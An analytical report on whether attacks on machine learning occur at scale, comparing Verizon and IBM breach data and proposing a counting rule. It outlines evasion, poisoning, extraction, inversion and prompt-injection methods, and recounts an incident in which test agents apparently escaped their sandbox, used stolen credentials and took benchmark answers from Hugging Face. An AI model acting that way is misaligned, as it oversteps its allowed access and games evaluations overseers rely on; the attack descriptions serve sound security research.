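# Have attacks on machine learning happened at scale? What breach data show and what they cannot show

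## What counts as an attack on machine learning, and what scale means

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting a model to data instead of writing rules by hand. Spam filters, fraud detectors, face-recognition gates and chatbots are all made this way, and they can be attacked in ways that ordinary software cannot. An attack on machine learning is a deliberate act that uses a model's inputs, outputs or training data to make it misbehave, corrupt it, copy it or extract protected information from it. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks since at least 2004, when two teams found ways past the simple classifiers in spam filters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts the number of papers on the subject since 2021 at more than 11,000.

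The published figures seem to conflict on whether, and how often, criminals, spies or vandals have done the same outside the laboratory. In IBM's 2026 study, more than 20% of breached organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application. Verizon's yearly study, the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (Hylender, Langlois, Pinto and colleagues, 2026), draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Among its AI findings, it gives prominence to criminals who use generative AI to pick targets and write malware. Both can be right, because breaking into a model is different from using one to help break into something else. Whether attacks on machine learning have happened at scale depends on which events are counted and what the count is divided by.

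### Five ways to attack a model

Evasion means changing an input so that a model misclassifies it. In one well-known experiment researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and a vision system misread signs that any driver would still have recognised. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the usual mathematical form. If f is the model, x the original input and y the right answer, the attacker looks for an altered input x′ with

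‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The altered input must stay within a small distance ε of the original and make the model give a wrong answer. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can calculate the change directly. An attacker who doesn't know them can send queries and observe the answers, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with training data or a model so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Publishers of large image collections often distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pictures. An attacker can buy some of the domains on the list and replace the content, so that anyone who later downloads the collection trains on the attacker's material. A common aim is to plant a backdoor, which makes the model give the answer the attacker chose when its input contains a trigger, such as a small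 white square in the corner of a picture. Without the trigger, the model works normally.

In model extraction, the attacker copies a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. For example, an attacker can send sentences to a commercial translation service and train a new model on the sentences and their translations. With enough of these pairs, the new model will translate much as the original does.

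Model inversion works back from a model's outputs to the data behind it. For example, if a hospital trains a model on patients with a rare disease, an outsider can run a named person's record through the model and check whether the error falls below a threshold. Models tend to fit the records they trained on better than records they have never seen, so the outsider can conclude from a low error that the person was in the training set and therefore has the disease. Usage of the term varies, which makes datasets harder to compare. Vassilev and colleagues would call the hospital example "membership inference", while Raff and colleagues use "inversion" to cover theft of the model as well. Below, "inversion" always refers to attacks on the training data and "extraction" to attacks on the model.

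Prompt injection is the newest of the five and applies to language models. The attacker places text where the model will treat it as an instruction, against the wishes of its user or operator. This works because the model receives the developer's instructions and the outside text as a single sequence. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV, in white text on a white page, telling the screening model to rank the applicant first. An attacker can also type the instruction directly into the chat window, which is called a jailbreak when the purpose is to get past the model's refusals.

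### Events that look similar

People most often confuse attacks on machine learning with AI-enabled attacks, in which the attacker uses AI as a tool, whatever the target. Hylender and colleagues found that the median attacker in their data had researched or used AI help in 15 documented techniques, and some in 40 or 50. Fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware observations involved techniques with little or no precedent in known malware. These findings describe how criminals work, but they don't show whether anyone attacked a model, since the victims may not have had any models.

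Some attacks are ordinary intrusions into systems that happen to host AI, as when a thief gets into a server through an unpatched flaw and copies the files. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on hosting platforms to the existing cybersecurity taxonomies and keep their own for attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Under this division, a thief who copies the file of model parameters from a disk has stolen the model but has not committed model extraction, because the theft did not go through the model's outputs. The company's loss may be the same, but the defence differs, since the parameters are protected by patching and access control like any other file. A count that mixes the two cannot show whether models themselves are a weak point.

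Shadow AI, meaning employees' use of AI services that their organisation has not approved, causes data leaks that involve no attacker. For example, an employee who pastes a customer list into a chatbot to tidy up the formatting sends that data outside the organisation.

Demonstrated attacks are harder to exclude, because many of them involve real products. Researchers got malicious files past the AI malware detector made by the antivirus company Cylance. Others got past the email protection of Proofpoint, a security firm, by training an imitation of its model and studying the imitation. Both cases appear in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI maintained by the non-profit MITRE. Vassilev and colleagues state that both were demonstrations by researchers and did not lead to attacks in the wild.

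### Incidents and breaches

Much of the best data on computer crime comes from studies of breaches, a narrower category than it sounds. Hylender and colleagues define an incident as a security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset. A breach is an incident in which data is confirmed, not just potentially, disclosed to an unauthorised party. They give the example of a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a website until it stops responding. This is an incident but usually not a breach, because the attacker rarely obtains data. Their 2026 dataset holds more than 31,000 incidents, of which roughly 9,000 were not breaches.

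Set the five attack types against that definition and most of them do not obviously qualify.

| Attack | What the attacker gains | A breach in Verizon's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A wrong answer from the model | No, unless the wrong answer opens a way to data |
| Poisoning | A model that misbehaves later | Usually not |
| Model extraction | A working copy of the model | Arguable: the model is proprietary, but no stored record leaves |
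| Model inversion | Facts about the training data | Yes, if someone confirms it |
| Prompt injection | Whatever the model can do or read | Only if data gets out |

A fraudster who fools the model behind a face check can collect someone else's unemployment benefit without any data reaching an unauthorised person. A study that includes only breaches would leave this case out, even if its investigators knew every detail. It would also leave out denial-of-service attacks that use inputs designed to make a model consume so much time and electricity that other users cannot get through. A breach study can therefore contain very few attacks on machine learning even if many occurred.

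### A counting rule

Raff and colleagues reviewed published "real-world" cases, most of them from ATLAS. They counted a case as real-world if it happened outside academia, to an organisation that did not want it, and with malicious intent. The cases often did not meet these conditions. Some used curated datasets and no complete system. In others, academics tested their method on a live product without malice, or a third party found the weakness and reported it to the vendor, who fixed it.

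They also marked cases down when an attacker would have had an easier way to achieve the same goal, when the attack would not have served any plausible attacker's purpose, or when a defence outside machine learning would have stopped it. Those are good reasons to think an attack unlikely, but they should not affect a count of past attacks, because an attack still happened even if the attacker could have chosen an easier method.

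A workable rule for counting has four tests, and a case has to pass all of them.

1. Intent: somebody meant to do harm, or to gain at the expense of the system's owner or users.
2. Real use: the system was serving customers, staff or the public at the time.
3. Model: the model itself was the target or the route, by way of its inputs, outputs or training data.
4. Effect: the model did misbehave, change, give up protected information or yield a copy.

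The effect test excludes failed attempts. A web page with hidden instructions that no model ever obeys is evidence of what attackers would like to do, but such pages should be counted separately from successful attacks. Anyone can post a thousand of them in an afternoon, so including them could inflate the total without limit. The intent test excludes bug hunters and people who jailbreak a chatbot to hear it swear. A criminal who jailbreaks a chatbot and then has it write malware has committed both an attack on a model and an AI-enabled attack, so the case should be counted once in each category.

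Attacks count here whether or not they took skill, though the literature is divided on this. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages within a day. Vassilev and colleagues call Tay the first real-world example of poisoning, but Raff and colleagues leave it out of their case studies because people did it by hand, without an algorithm. It counts under the definition at the top of this section, which depends on what happened to the model. Including such attacks probably raises the total considerably, because crude methods take less effort than sophisticated ones.

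### Hard cases

Raff and colleagues describe a facial-recognition service whose training data and code anyone could download because a web service was badly configured. The case fails the model test, since the way in was a server setting. It may also fail on intent, if the only visitor was the person who reported it. Under Verizon's definitions, it would not be a breach until someone confirmed that an unauthorised party had the data. The leak matters for later attacks because an attacker with the code and training data can work out evasive inputs directly instead of by trial and error. If someone then used such inputs against the live service, that would be a separate event and would count as an attack on machine learning.

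Stolen keys are easier to classify. Suppose a thief finds the access key to a company's account with a model provider and runs up a large bill generating text. The thief acts intentionally, the system is in real use, and the company is affected. But the model works as it does for any other customer, so this is theft of a service and fails the model test. It would pass if the thief used the access to jailbreak the model or to collect enough answers to train a copy.

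This report counts an attack as poisoning only if it changes a model. A software package can be called "poisoned" without meeting that test. AI tools depend on third-party code libraries, and attackers sometimes slip malicious code into one. If the code only steals passwords from the machines that install it, the event is an ordinary supply-chain attack, even if every victim was an AI developer. Vassilev and colleagues describe a research attack that would qualify as poisoning, in which the attacker manipulates the random numbers used in training so that the finished model does badly on classes the attacker chooses. A model file containing a password stealer that runs when someone opens it is a borderline case. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "model poisoning" for supply-chain attacks in which a supplier's model carries malicious code, so their wording might cover it. This report excludes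 it unless the model's own behaviour changes.

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the hardest case to classify because AI was involved in every part of it. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole campaign to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not know whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, with their usual refusals reduced. The models broke out of their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's solutions, and took solutions from its production database.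 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later identified an internal research model as the main driver.

The intruder got in through a malicious dataset, which exploited two features of the software that loads and configures datasets to run commands on a server. This was not poisoning, because no model had to learn anything from the dataset. From there the agents collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters. Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models it hosts. Hugging Face was in real use and suffered real damage, but the case fails the model test. On the available evidence it also fails the effect test, which concerns effects on a model.

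Intent is less clear. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and that it had made every destructive call to the cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the action. But the agent used stolen credentials, and a person who broke into a company to steal exam answers would not be excused for taking care not to damage anything. The count does not depend on whether a model can have malicious intent.

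That leaves the Hugging Face incident as an attack with AI. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented it as a move from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. That description fits, though the incident strains the definition of an AI-enabled attack because no person directed the agent at Hugging Face. It is also a breach in Verizon's sense, because data demonstrably reached an unauthorized party. It should not be counted as an attack on machine learning, although a tally of "AI security incidents" would surely include it.

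### Scale needs a denominator

A few well-documented cases are enough to prove that attacks happen, but showing that they happen at scale requires a prevalence, meaning the share of a stated population (breaches, organisations or deployed systems) affected in a stated period. The same attacks can seem common or rare depending on which population is chosen.

A hypothetical country has 10,000 organisations, which suffer 1,000 data breaches in a year. Two thousand of the organisations run machine learning models, 25,000 in total. That year, attackers carry out 50 attacks that pass all four tests. Each attack targets a different model, and the 50 models belong to 40 organisations. Ten of the attacks disclose data, and each of those ten is one of the year's 1,000 breaches.

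| Population | Affected | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| All organisations | 40 | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| Organisations that run models | 40 | 2,000 | 2% |
| Deployed models | 50 | 25,000 | 0.2% |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest, though all of them are correct. Dividing all 50 attacks by the 1,000 breaches to get 5% would be wrong, because 40 of the 50 attacks were not breaches. A share can also change when the attacks don't. If a rise in ransomware doubles the number of breaches, the 1% falls to 0.5% even though attacks on models continue at the same rate.

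For some decisions the relevant population is smaller still. Raff and colleagues consider a firm deciding whether to harden a model against evasion, which usually makes it a little less accurate on normal inputs. They let p be the fraction of all predictions that are attacks, A the accuracy of the ordinary model and z the accuracy lost to hardening. If every mistake costs the same, and leaving aside the expense of training, the firm breaks even at z = A × p. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of predictions are attacks, the hardened model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. If each of the 25,000 invented models made a million predictions a year, and each of the fifty attacks involved a single prediction, two predictions in a billion would be attacks, and hardening every model could justify almost no loss of accuracy. This result depends heavily on the assumption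 that all mistakes cost the same. Raff and colleagues point out that an adversarial mistake can cost orders of magnitude more, because a loan to a fraudster may be gone for good while one to an honest borrower would be recoverable.

The numerator also needs a unit. Suppose an attacker publishes a free model with a backdoor, and 5,000 developers build on it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived the kind of further training these developers would do. If the backdoor survives here, the case could be counted as one attack or as 5,000. Counting acts measures how active attackers are, and counting victims measures how far the harm spread. Either unit works, as long as nobody compares one study's count of acts with another's count of victims.

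Hylender and colleagues explain that the cases in the 2026 edition of Verizon's study took place between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, and that the following months went into collecting and analysing them. The Hugging Face intrusion happened in July 2026, so the next edition is the earliest that could include it.

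## What investigated breach cases show

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* contains no figure for attacks on machine learning. In about 120 pages, Hylender and colleagues never mention prompt injection, data poisoning or model theft. The closest they come is a single sentence about people jailbreaking a chatbot. The missing figure doesn't show that they looked for such attacks among their breaches and found none. They may not have counted them, or their records may hold too little detail for anyone to do so. How they build the dataset helps to settle which explanation is right.

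### How a case gets into the dataset

Verizon investigates some of the cases itself. Others come from public disclosures and from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces, insurance brokers and reinsurers. The 2026 edition covers 31,861 incidents, of which 22,625 are breaches, from organisations in 145 countries. Contributors leave out anything that would identify a victim.

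Every case is coded in the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, or VERIS. A VERIS record lists who was behind the event (the actor), what they did (the action), what they did it to (the asset), and whether the asset lost confidentiality, integrity or availability (the attribute). Some contributors fill in VERIS records directly, and Verizon's team converts the files of those who use their own format. Conversion cannot add details that the contributor never recorded. If a forensic firm's form has no field for AI, an intrusion that began with a chatbot may reach Verizon as an intrusion through a web server.

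The case must then meet the report's criteria for inclusion. VERIS has labels for suspected incidents and near misses, but the report includes only confirmed incidents. Each needs at least one known category of action and at least seven codes across 34 fields. Confirmed data breaches and distributed denial-of-service attacks can be included with fewer codes. Evasion and poisoning rarely disclose data, so an investigator usually has to document them more fully than a stolen database. The report also leaves out harm to private individuals when no organisation suffered a loss. For example, it would exclude a well-documented case in which a hidden instruction made someone's personal AI assistant send money to a stranger.

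Many of the records that do qualify contain little detail. For this edition, the team expanded its bulk collection of data on large extortion and espionage campaigns and on ransomware groups' activity, which helped make the number of breaches the largest in the study's 19 editions. The size of the victim is unknown in 15,006 of the 22,625 breaches, or about two thirds. The specific kind of asset is known in only 9,723, or 43%. Some records contain little more than the name of a ransomware group and the fact that some internal data was taken, so calling them "investigated" overstates what is known. Nobody could tell from such a record whether a model had been involved.

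The mix of cases looks different where contributors have to report more. Government bodies often face stricter reporting rules than private firms, and staff errors make up 31% of their breaches, compared with about 8% in the whole dataset. Hylender and colleagues treat those rules, and the small number of contributors who supply government cases, as likelier explanations than government staff making more errors.

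### How VERIS would record an attack on a model

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot that can look up orders. Someone types an instruction that overrides the bot's rules, and the bot prints other customers' names and addresses. The case passes all four tests of the counting rule and is also a breach. Most of the coding is easy. The actor is external, the attribute is confidentiality, and the stolen data is personal.

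The action is harder to classify. It resembles social engineering, because the attacker got the bot to comply by talking to it, but VERIS keeps its Social category for tricks played on people. Hylender and colleagues jokingly add "No AI chatbots allowed" to their description of the Person asset, which rules out Social here. That leaves Hacking, which covers deliberate attempts to reach or harm information by getting around a system's logical safeguards. Of the five kinds of asset in the report (servers, people, user devices, network equipment and storage media), the one affected would probably be a server, because a model has to run on a machine.

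Within Hacking, the coder picks a narrower code, which VERIS calls a variety. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has matched VERIS codes to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the techniques that intruders use. Its mapping for VERIS 1.4.0 covers 53 codes under Hacking and 51 under Malware. An older mapping by the Center includes a Hacking code called "Abuse of functionality". This would fit the chatbot attack fairly well, since the chatbot is meant to look up addresses and the attacker got it to do so for the wrong person. But the same code also covers intruders who misuse the administration tools and task scheduler built into Windows. A coder who disliked the fit could choose "Other". In both cases the attack would be counted among the 64% of breaches that involved hacking, and no reader of the report could pick it out.

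Poisoning fits the VERIS scheme as a loss of integrity. VERIS defines integrity as an asset keeping its original or authorised "state, content and function", and a poisoned model has lost at least the last of these. Evasion is harder to classify because it leaves the model and its data unchanged. Hylender and colleagues count it as a loss of integrity when a phishing email manipulates a person into clicking a link, so a coder could reasonably say the same of a fooled model. But a coder could just as easily record a fraudulent payment without mentioning the model that approved it.

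A dedicated code would solve part of this and would be easy to add, because the maintainers of VERIS keep the list of allowed codes in a separate file, which they may update more often than the scheme itself. But the code would be useful only once contributors applied it, and those who use their own formats would have to start recording the same thing. None of the codes that Hylender and colleagues discuss in their text is specific to models.

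### What Verizon reports about AI

Verizon still covers AI at length in the report. The longest passage describes a study with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic supplied data from March 2025 to February 2026 on 793 threat actors it had taken action against for breaking its usage policy. Their requests included malware development and other malicious hacking. Anthropic sorted their activity by ATT&CK technique, and Verizon's team estimated how unusual each technique was by counting the known malicious programs and hacking tools that already used it. The median count was 55, so most of the help was with techniques for which attackers already had plenty of tools. Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of the 793 actors as high or critical risk.

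Under the counting rule, these are AI-enabled attacks, and any actor who jailbroke Claude also attacked a model. All 793 actors broke the policy, but some may have asked an innocent-sounding question and received a normal answer, which requires no jailbreak. Hylender and colleagues do not say how many had to get past a refusal, so the number of actors in this dataset who attacked a model could be anywhere from none to 793.

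Sorting by ATT&CK also limits what the study could have found. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense explains that ATT&CK describes how outsiders break into computer networks and operate inside them. MITRE catalogues attacks on AI separately, in ATLAS. If one of the 793 had asked Claude for help poisoning a competitor's training data, ATT&CK would have had no obvious category for the request. The finding that fewer than 2.5% of observations involved rare techniques has the same limit, because "rare" means rare within ATT&CK.

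Even for AI-enabled attacks, this data corresponds only loosely to actual breaches. Phishing accounted for 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but it was the first step in only 16% of the breaches in Verizon's data, the same share as the year before. Hylender and colleagues suggest that AI may help weaker groups write decent English without making their emails any more successful against organisations. They worry more about software vulnerabilities, which accounted for 32% of the AI-assisted entry techniques. The share of breaches that began with a vulnerability also rose from 20% to 31%, though the two datasets cannot show that AI caused the rise.

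The shadow AI figures come from data loss prevention software, which detects company data being sent where it shouldn't go. About 45% of employees now use AI on corporate devices at least once every 15 days, up from 15% a year earlier. This figure includes approved use. Of the employees who use AI services on corporate devices, 67% do so through non-company accounts. At the average company, more than 15% of users have installed unauthorised AI browser extensions, which often collect whatever the user is viewing. Source code is the most common type of data that employees submit to outside AI tools, and 3.2% of the recorded events involved research or technical documents.

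Shadow AI doesn't count as an attack on machine learning, because it involves no attacker. If someone later extracted an employee's source code from a model trained on it, that would be model inversion, but Hylender and colleagues describe no such case.

In a short section on web traffic, Hylender and colleagues distinguish crawlers, which gather material for training models, from fetchers, which retrieve a page because a user or an AI agent needs it for a task. Between May and December 2025, crawler traffic grew by 32% a month and fetcher traffic by 4%, while human traffic barely changed. They treat this as a problem of bandwidth and intellectual property, but crawlers could also bring poisoned web pages into training data, and fetchers could deliver hidden instructions to a model. The figures don't show whether attackers use either route.

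The jailbreaking sentence is in the report's review of the year, which Verizon's threat researchers compiled from their monthly briefings, not from the coded cases. The entry for February 2025 describes "100% successful jailbreaking campaigns" against DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to make it generate malicious code, but doesn't name who ran them. The 100% figure suggests that researchers ran a fixed list of prompts, because nobody counts criminals' failed attempts. If so, this was a demonstrated attack and fails the intent test.

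Other entries in the review describe attackers who used AI. The Russian hacking group APT28 experimented with LameHug, malware that had Alibaba's Qwen model write code on demand. PromptLock used a language model to generate scripts for encrypting a victim's files. An AI agent wrote the malware framework VoidLink in six days.

| Finding | Where the data comes from | Result under the counting rule |
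|---|---|---|
| 793 threat actors who misused Claude | Anthropic's enforcement records | AI-enabled attacks; an unknown number also jailbroke a model |
| Employees' use of AI tools | Data loss prevention software | Shadow AI: no attacker |
| Growth of AI crawlers and fetchers | Web traffic | No attack |
| LameHug, PromptLock, VoidLink | Threat researchers' briefings | AI-enabled malware |
| Jailbreaks of DeepSeek-R1 | Threat researchers' briefings | Attack on a model; intent unknown, probably a demonstration |

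None of the five comes from the 22,625 breaches. Verizon's team had doubted for a couple of years that attackers' use of AI would measurably change real incidents. It went to Anthropic partly because it also wondered whether victims would notice the use of AI at all. Attacks on models present a similar problem, because the companies that run the models hold the prompts and answers, and a forensic firm that arrives after a breach may have neither.

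### Zero, no count, or no possible count

Hylender and colleagues at Verizon probably did not count attacks on machine learning. If they had searched 22,625 breaches and found none, that would have been a striking result, and a natural one to include in a report with this much material on AI. They are usually open about such gaps. For operational technology, the equipment that runs factories and power stations, they explain that information is too sparse for a detailed analysis and give the nearest figure they have, almost 800 incidents at mining and utility companies. They make no similar remark about attacks on models.

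A count would also have been impossible for a large part of the dataset, since a prompt injection can't be identified from a record that doesn't give the kind of asset or the method of attack. The other records might have allowed a partial count, but someone would have had to check the contributors' original notes, because the codes alone probably wouldn't distinguish a manipulated chatbot from a misused Windows tool.

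An attack that has no code of its own could easily be recorded as "Other". This is the second most common action variety in breaches, behind ransomware at 48% and ahead of stolen credentials at 36%, so it accounts for between about 7,000 and 9,400 of the 19,550 breaches in which the variety is known. The report explains "Other" in two ways. According to the methodology appendix, it means that the investigators knew what happened but VERIS had no code for it, which would fit an attack on a model. The main text, discussing this year's cases, describes it as a placeholder for hacking and malware that the team could not classify because it saw too little.

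The second explanation is far more plausible for a group this large. Attackers did not invent thousands of new methods in a year, and collecting ransomware cases in bulk would produce vague records like these. The size of "Other" is therefore not evidence of many attacks on models, though the category could include a few dozen without making a visible difference.

The team's rules for small numbers would also have made a few cases hard to see. The team does not analyse samples of fewer than five, and it avoids counts and percentages for samples of fewer than thirty. Twenty-nine attacks on models would be 0.13% of all breaches, too few to appear in a chart of the most common actions or to get their own breakdown. But the rules don't fully explain why the report doesn't mention such attacks, because it does print some tiny totals, such as three denial-of-service incidents with confirmed disclosure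 of data. Hylender and colleagues could have mentioned a few prompt injections in the same way.

They also assume that a unique finding more likely reflects a problem in data collection than a real surprise. This is sensible for a dataset converted from many different formats, and it protects readers from many false findings. But the first few examples of a new kind of attack will look very much like coding errors.

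Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote one of the report's appendices, warns that the 48% for ransomware does not mean that an organisation has a 48% chance of being hit, because it covers only organisations that had a detected and reported breach. Any future figure on prompt injection would have the same limit.

### Comparing one edition with another

The same five patterns lead the list in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions: system intrusion, social engineering, basic web application attacks, errors and misuse of privileges. System intrusion, which includes most ransomware, rose from 36% to 53% to 61% of breaches, while errors fell from 25% to 12% to 8%. The falling share of errors does not show that staff became more careful, because the dataset also took in far more ransomware cases. Hylender and colleagues acknowledge that ransomware may be overrepresented because samples are so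 plentiful. A small, steady number of attacks on models would also have shrunk as a share of breaches over this period.

Changes in coding can have effects just as large. The 2025 edition put network equipment at 0.3% of breaches. Verizon's team has since moved remote-access devices from the server category to the network category, which raises that year's figure to 1.5%. The 2026 figure is 5%, so the share did rise, but anyone comparing the two printed reports would think it had risen from 0.3% rather than 1.5%.

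Similarly, the share of breaches that began with stolen credentials fell from 22% to 13%, but about three points of that drop came from the team's decision to track pretexting, in which an attacker tricks someone in a live conversation, as a separate first step. These decisions improved the data but made it harder to compare with the previous year's. A code for attacks on models would do the same on a larger scale, because the series would start from zero. If a later edition reports a sudden rise in prompt injections, it would be worth checking first whether VERIS has just added a code for them.

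## What surveys of organisations report

Surveys avoid the coding problem by asking organisations directly whether they have had a breach involving their AI. The best-known results come from the annual *Cost of a Data Breach* study, which IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts the interviews. The figure of more than 20% for breaches of AI models and applications comes from the 2026 edition.

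### How IBM and Ponemon collect their figures

For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), Ponemon held 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations in 16 countries and regions. Every organisation had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees all knew about the breach first-hand, but they ranged from security chiefs and IT staff to chief executives and heads of finance. This was the first edition with questions about the security of AI systems. IBM (2026) released the next edition in July 2026, covering 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Ponemon recruits a new sample each year and matches it to the previous one by features such as industry, headcount and size of breach.

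| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations, all with a recent breach | 600 | 602 |
| Reported a breach of an AI model or application | 13% | More than 20% |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Average cost of a breach of any kind | USD 4.44 million | USD 4.99 million |

The law firm Alston & Bird puts the 2026 share at 21%. In 2025, a further 8% of organisations did not know whether they had had such a breach (IBM, 2025).

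Access controls limit which people and programs may use a system. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), only 40% of organisations reported using them on AI models and data. If controls made no difference, about 60% of the organisations with an AI breach would be expected to lack them, but the reported figure was 92%. At 21%, about 126 of the 602 organisations had an AI breach, and about 116 of those lacked proper controls. That is roughly 32% of the organisations without controls and 4% of those with them. Hindsight probably explains some of the gap, since managers whose AI system has just leaked data are unlikely to describe its controls as proper.

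### What IBM counts as an AI breach

IBM's 2025 edition breaks the AI breaches down by type. The last two columns below convert its percentages into approximate numbers of organisations, using a base of 78 (13% of 600).

| Type of incident, 2025 | Share of AI breaches | Organisations | Share of all 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | 30% | 23 | 3.9% |
| Model inversion | 24% | 19 | 3.1% |
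| Model evasion | 21% | 16 | 2.7% |
| Prompt injection | 17% | 13 | 2.2% |
| Data poisoning | 15% | 12 | 2.0% |

Supply chain compromise, the largest category, includes compromised applications, plug-ins and APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data). If a thief uses a chatbot's plug-in to reach a customer database without going through the model, the case fails the model test in the counting rule. The other four categories correspond to attacks on machine learning. Interviewees could choose more than one type, but the shares add up to only 107%, so there can't have been much overlap. If all 78 organisations chose at least one of the five types, between 55 and 60 reported an attack on a model. That is 9 to 10% of the sample, and the share would be lower if some organisations chose none.

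For 2026, IBM reports that the two most common causes of AI breaches were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads (27%). SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a trade press article, concludes that the problem is mostly poor security hygiene and not people jailbreaking chatbots. IBM's own commentary is similar. This conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the figures. The two causes account for at most 54% of the AI breaches, and those breaches could also have involved attacks on the model. For example, an attacker could take over a plug-in and use it to feed hidden instructions to the chatbot, which would be both a compromised plug-in and a prompt injection.

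Some of the AI breaches may not have involved an attacker. The published AI figures do not separate malicious cases from accidents, and a cloud misconfiguration is often a mistake by the organisation's own staff. Across all breaches in the 2025 edition, 26% came from human error and 23% from IT failure.

IBM also defines a breach more loosely than Verizon does, because it counts cases where confidential records were "potentially put at risk", whereas Verizon requires confirmed disclosure. Only 31% of the organisations with an AI breach in 2025 said that attackers gained unauthorised access to sensitive data, and 29% reported a loss of data integrity. IBM reported in a press release that 60% of AI incidents led to compromised data. That figure looks like the sum of those two answers, and if so, it may be too high, because one organisation could give both. The 31% figure is closest to Verizon's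 definition and represents about 24 organisations, or 4% of the sample.

### Which organisations the percentages describe

Headlines tend to shorten "13% of breached organisations" to "13% of organisations". If, hypothetically, one organisation in ten had a breach in a given year, 13% of those would be 1.3% of all organisations, and 21% would be 2.1%. With any realistic breach rate, the share of all organisations would be much smaller than the share of breached ones.

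Like Verizon's breach count, the sample leaves out attacks that put no records at risk. It also leaves out organisations with unusually small or large breaches. The 2025 edition covers breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records, and Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives a range of 2,590 to 115,380 for 2026. A chatbot leak of 300 addresses would be too small to include.

IBM believes its sample leans towards organisations with more mature privacy and security programmes. Such organisations may suffer fewer attacks, or they may notice more of them. Ponemon did not test whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from the rest. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that IBM sells the identity, encryption and automation products that its findings favour, but adds that this doesn't make the data wrong.

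### Sampling error and small groups

If Ponemon had drawn its organisations at random, the usual 95% interval for a share p in a sample of n would be

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 2025, with 78 organisations out of 600, the confidence interval runs from about 10% to 16%. For 2026, 20% of 602 is about 120 organisations, and the interval runs from about 17% to 23%. The intervals don't overlap, and chance alone would rarely produce a rise that large. But IBM warns against using confidence intervals here, because Ponemon chose the organisations by judgement. The intervals assume random sampling, so the real uncertainty is greater.

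The 8% of organisations that didn't know in 2025 whether they'd had an AI breach are a bigger problem for the trend. If all of them had had one, the 2025 share would have been 21%, the same as in 2026. So part of the rise could come from organisations learning to recognise such breaches. Wider use of AI could also explain part of it, because it gives attackers more models to attack even if the risk to each one stays the same.

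The figures for single attack types are much less reliable. The formula gives an interval of roughly 9% to 25% of AI breaches for prompt injection, which 13 organisations reported in 2025. Inversion ranks above evasion by only two or three organisations.

IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at USD 6.07 million when it involved model inversion and USD 5.89 million when it involved prompt injection, compared with USD 4.99 million overall. If prompt injection made up the same share of AI breaches as in 2025, its average is based on about 21 organisations. Averages for groups this small can vary widely by chance. Such groups are not unusual in the study, which has a combined sample of 34 organisations for Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

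A few American victims could explain the whole difference. The average breach in the United States cost USD 11.5 million, according to Security Management. If American organisations made up 11% of the sample, as they did in 2025, the average everywhere else was about USD 4.2 million. A typical group of 21 would contain two or three American organisations. A group that happened to contain five would average about USD 5.9 million, even if prompt injection added nothing to the cost of a breach.

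IBM singled out these two types because they were the most expensive. The highest of several small-group averages is usually high partly by luck, so a repeat of the study would probably give lower figures, and it would be unwise to base a budget on the USD 6.07 million. In the 2025 edition, breaches in which attackers targeted the organisation's AI cost USD 4.46 million on average, almost exactly the same as breaches in general.

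### Errors that a larger sample would not fix

Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows. With 60,000 organisations, the interval around 13% would extend less than a third of a percentage point either way. But if interviewees misunderstood the question, the share who did so would be the same in a sample of 60,000 as in one of 600.

When an event is rare, false reports can outnumber true ones even if the error rate is modest. Suppose 30 of the 600 organisations really had an AI breach and all of them reported it. If one in twelve of the other 570 wrongly said yes, that would add about 48, and the survey would show 78 organisations, or 13%. The true share would be 5%, well below the interval of 10% to 16%. Wrongly answering no matters less, because only the 30 breached organisations can make that mistake.

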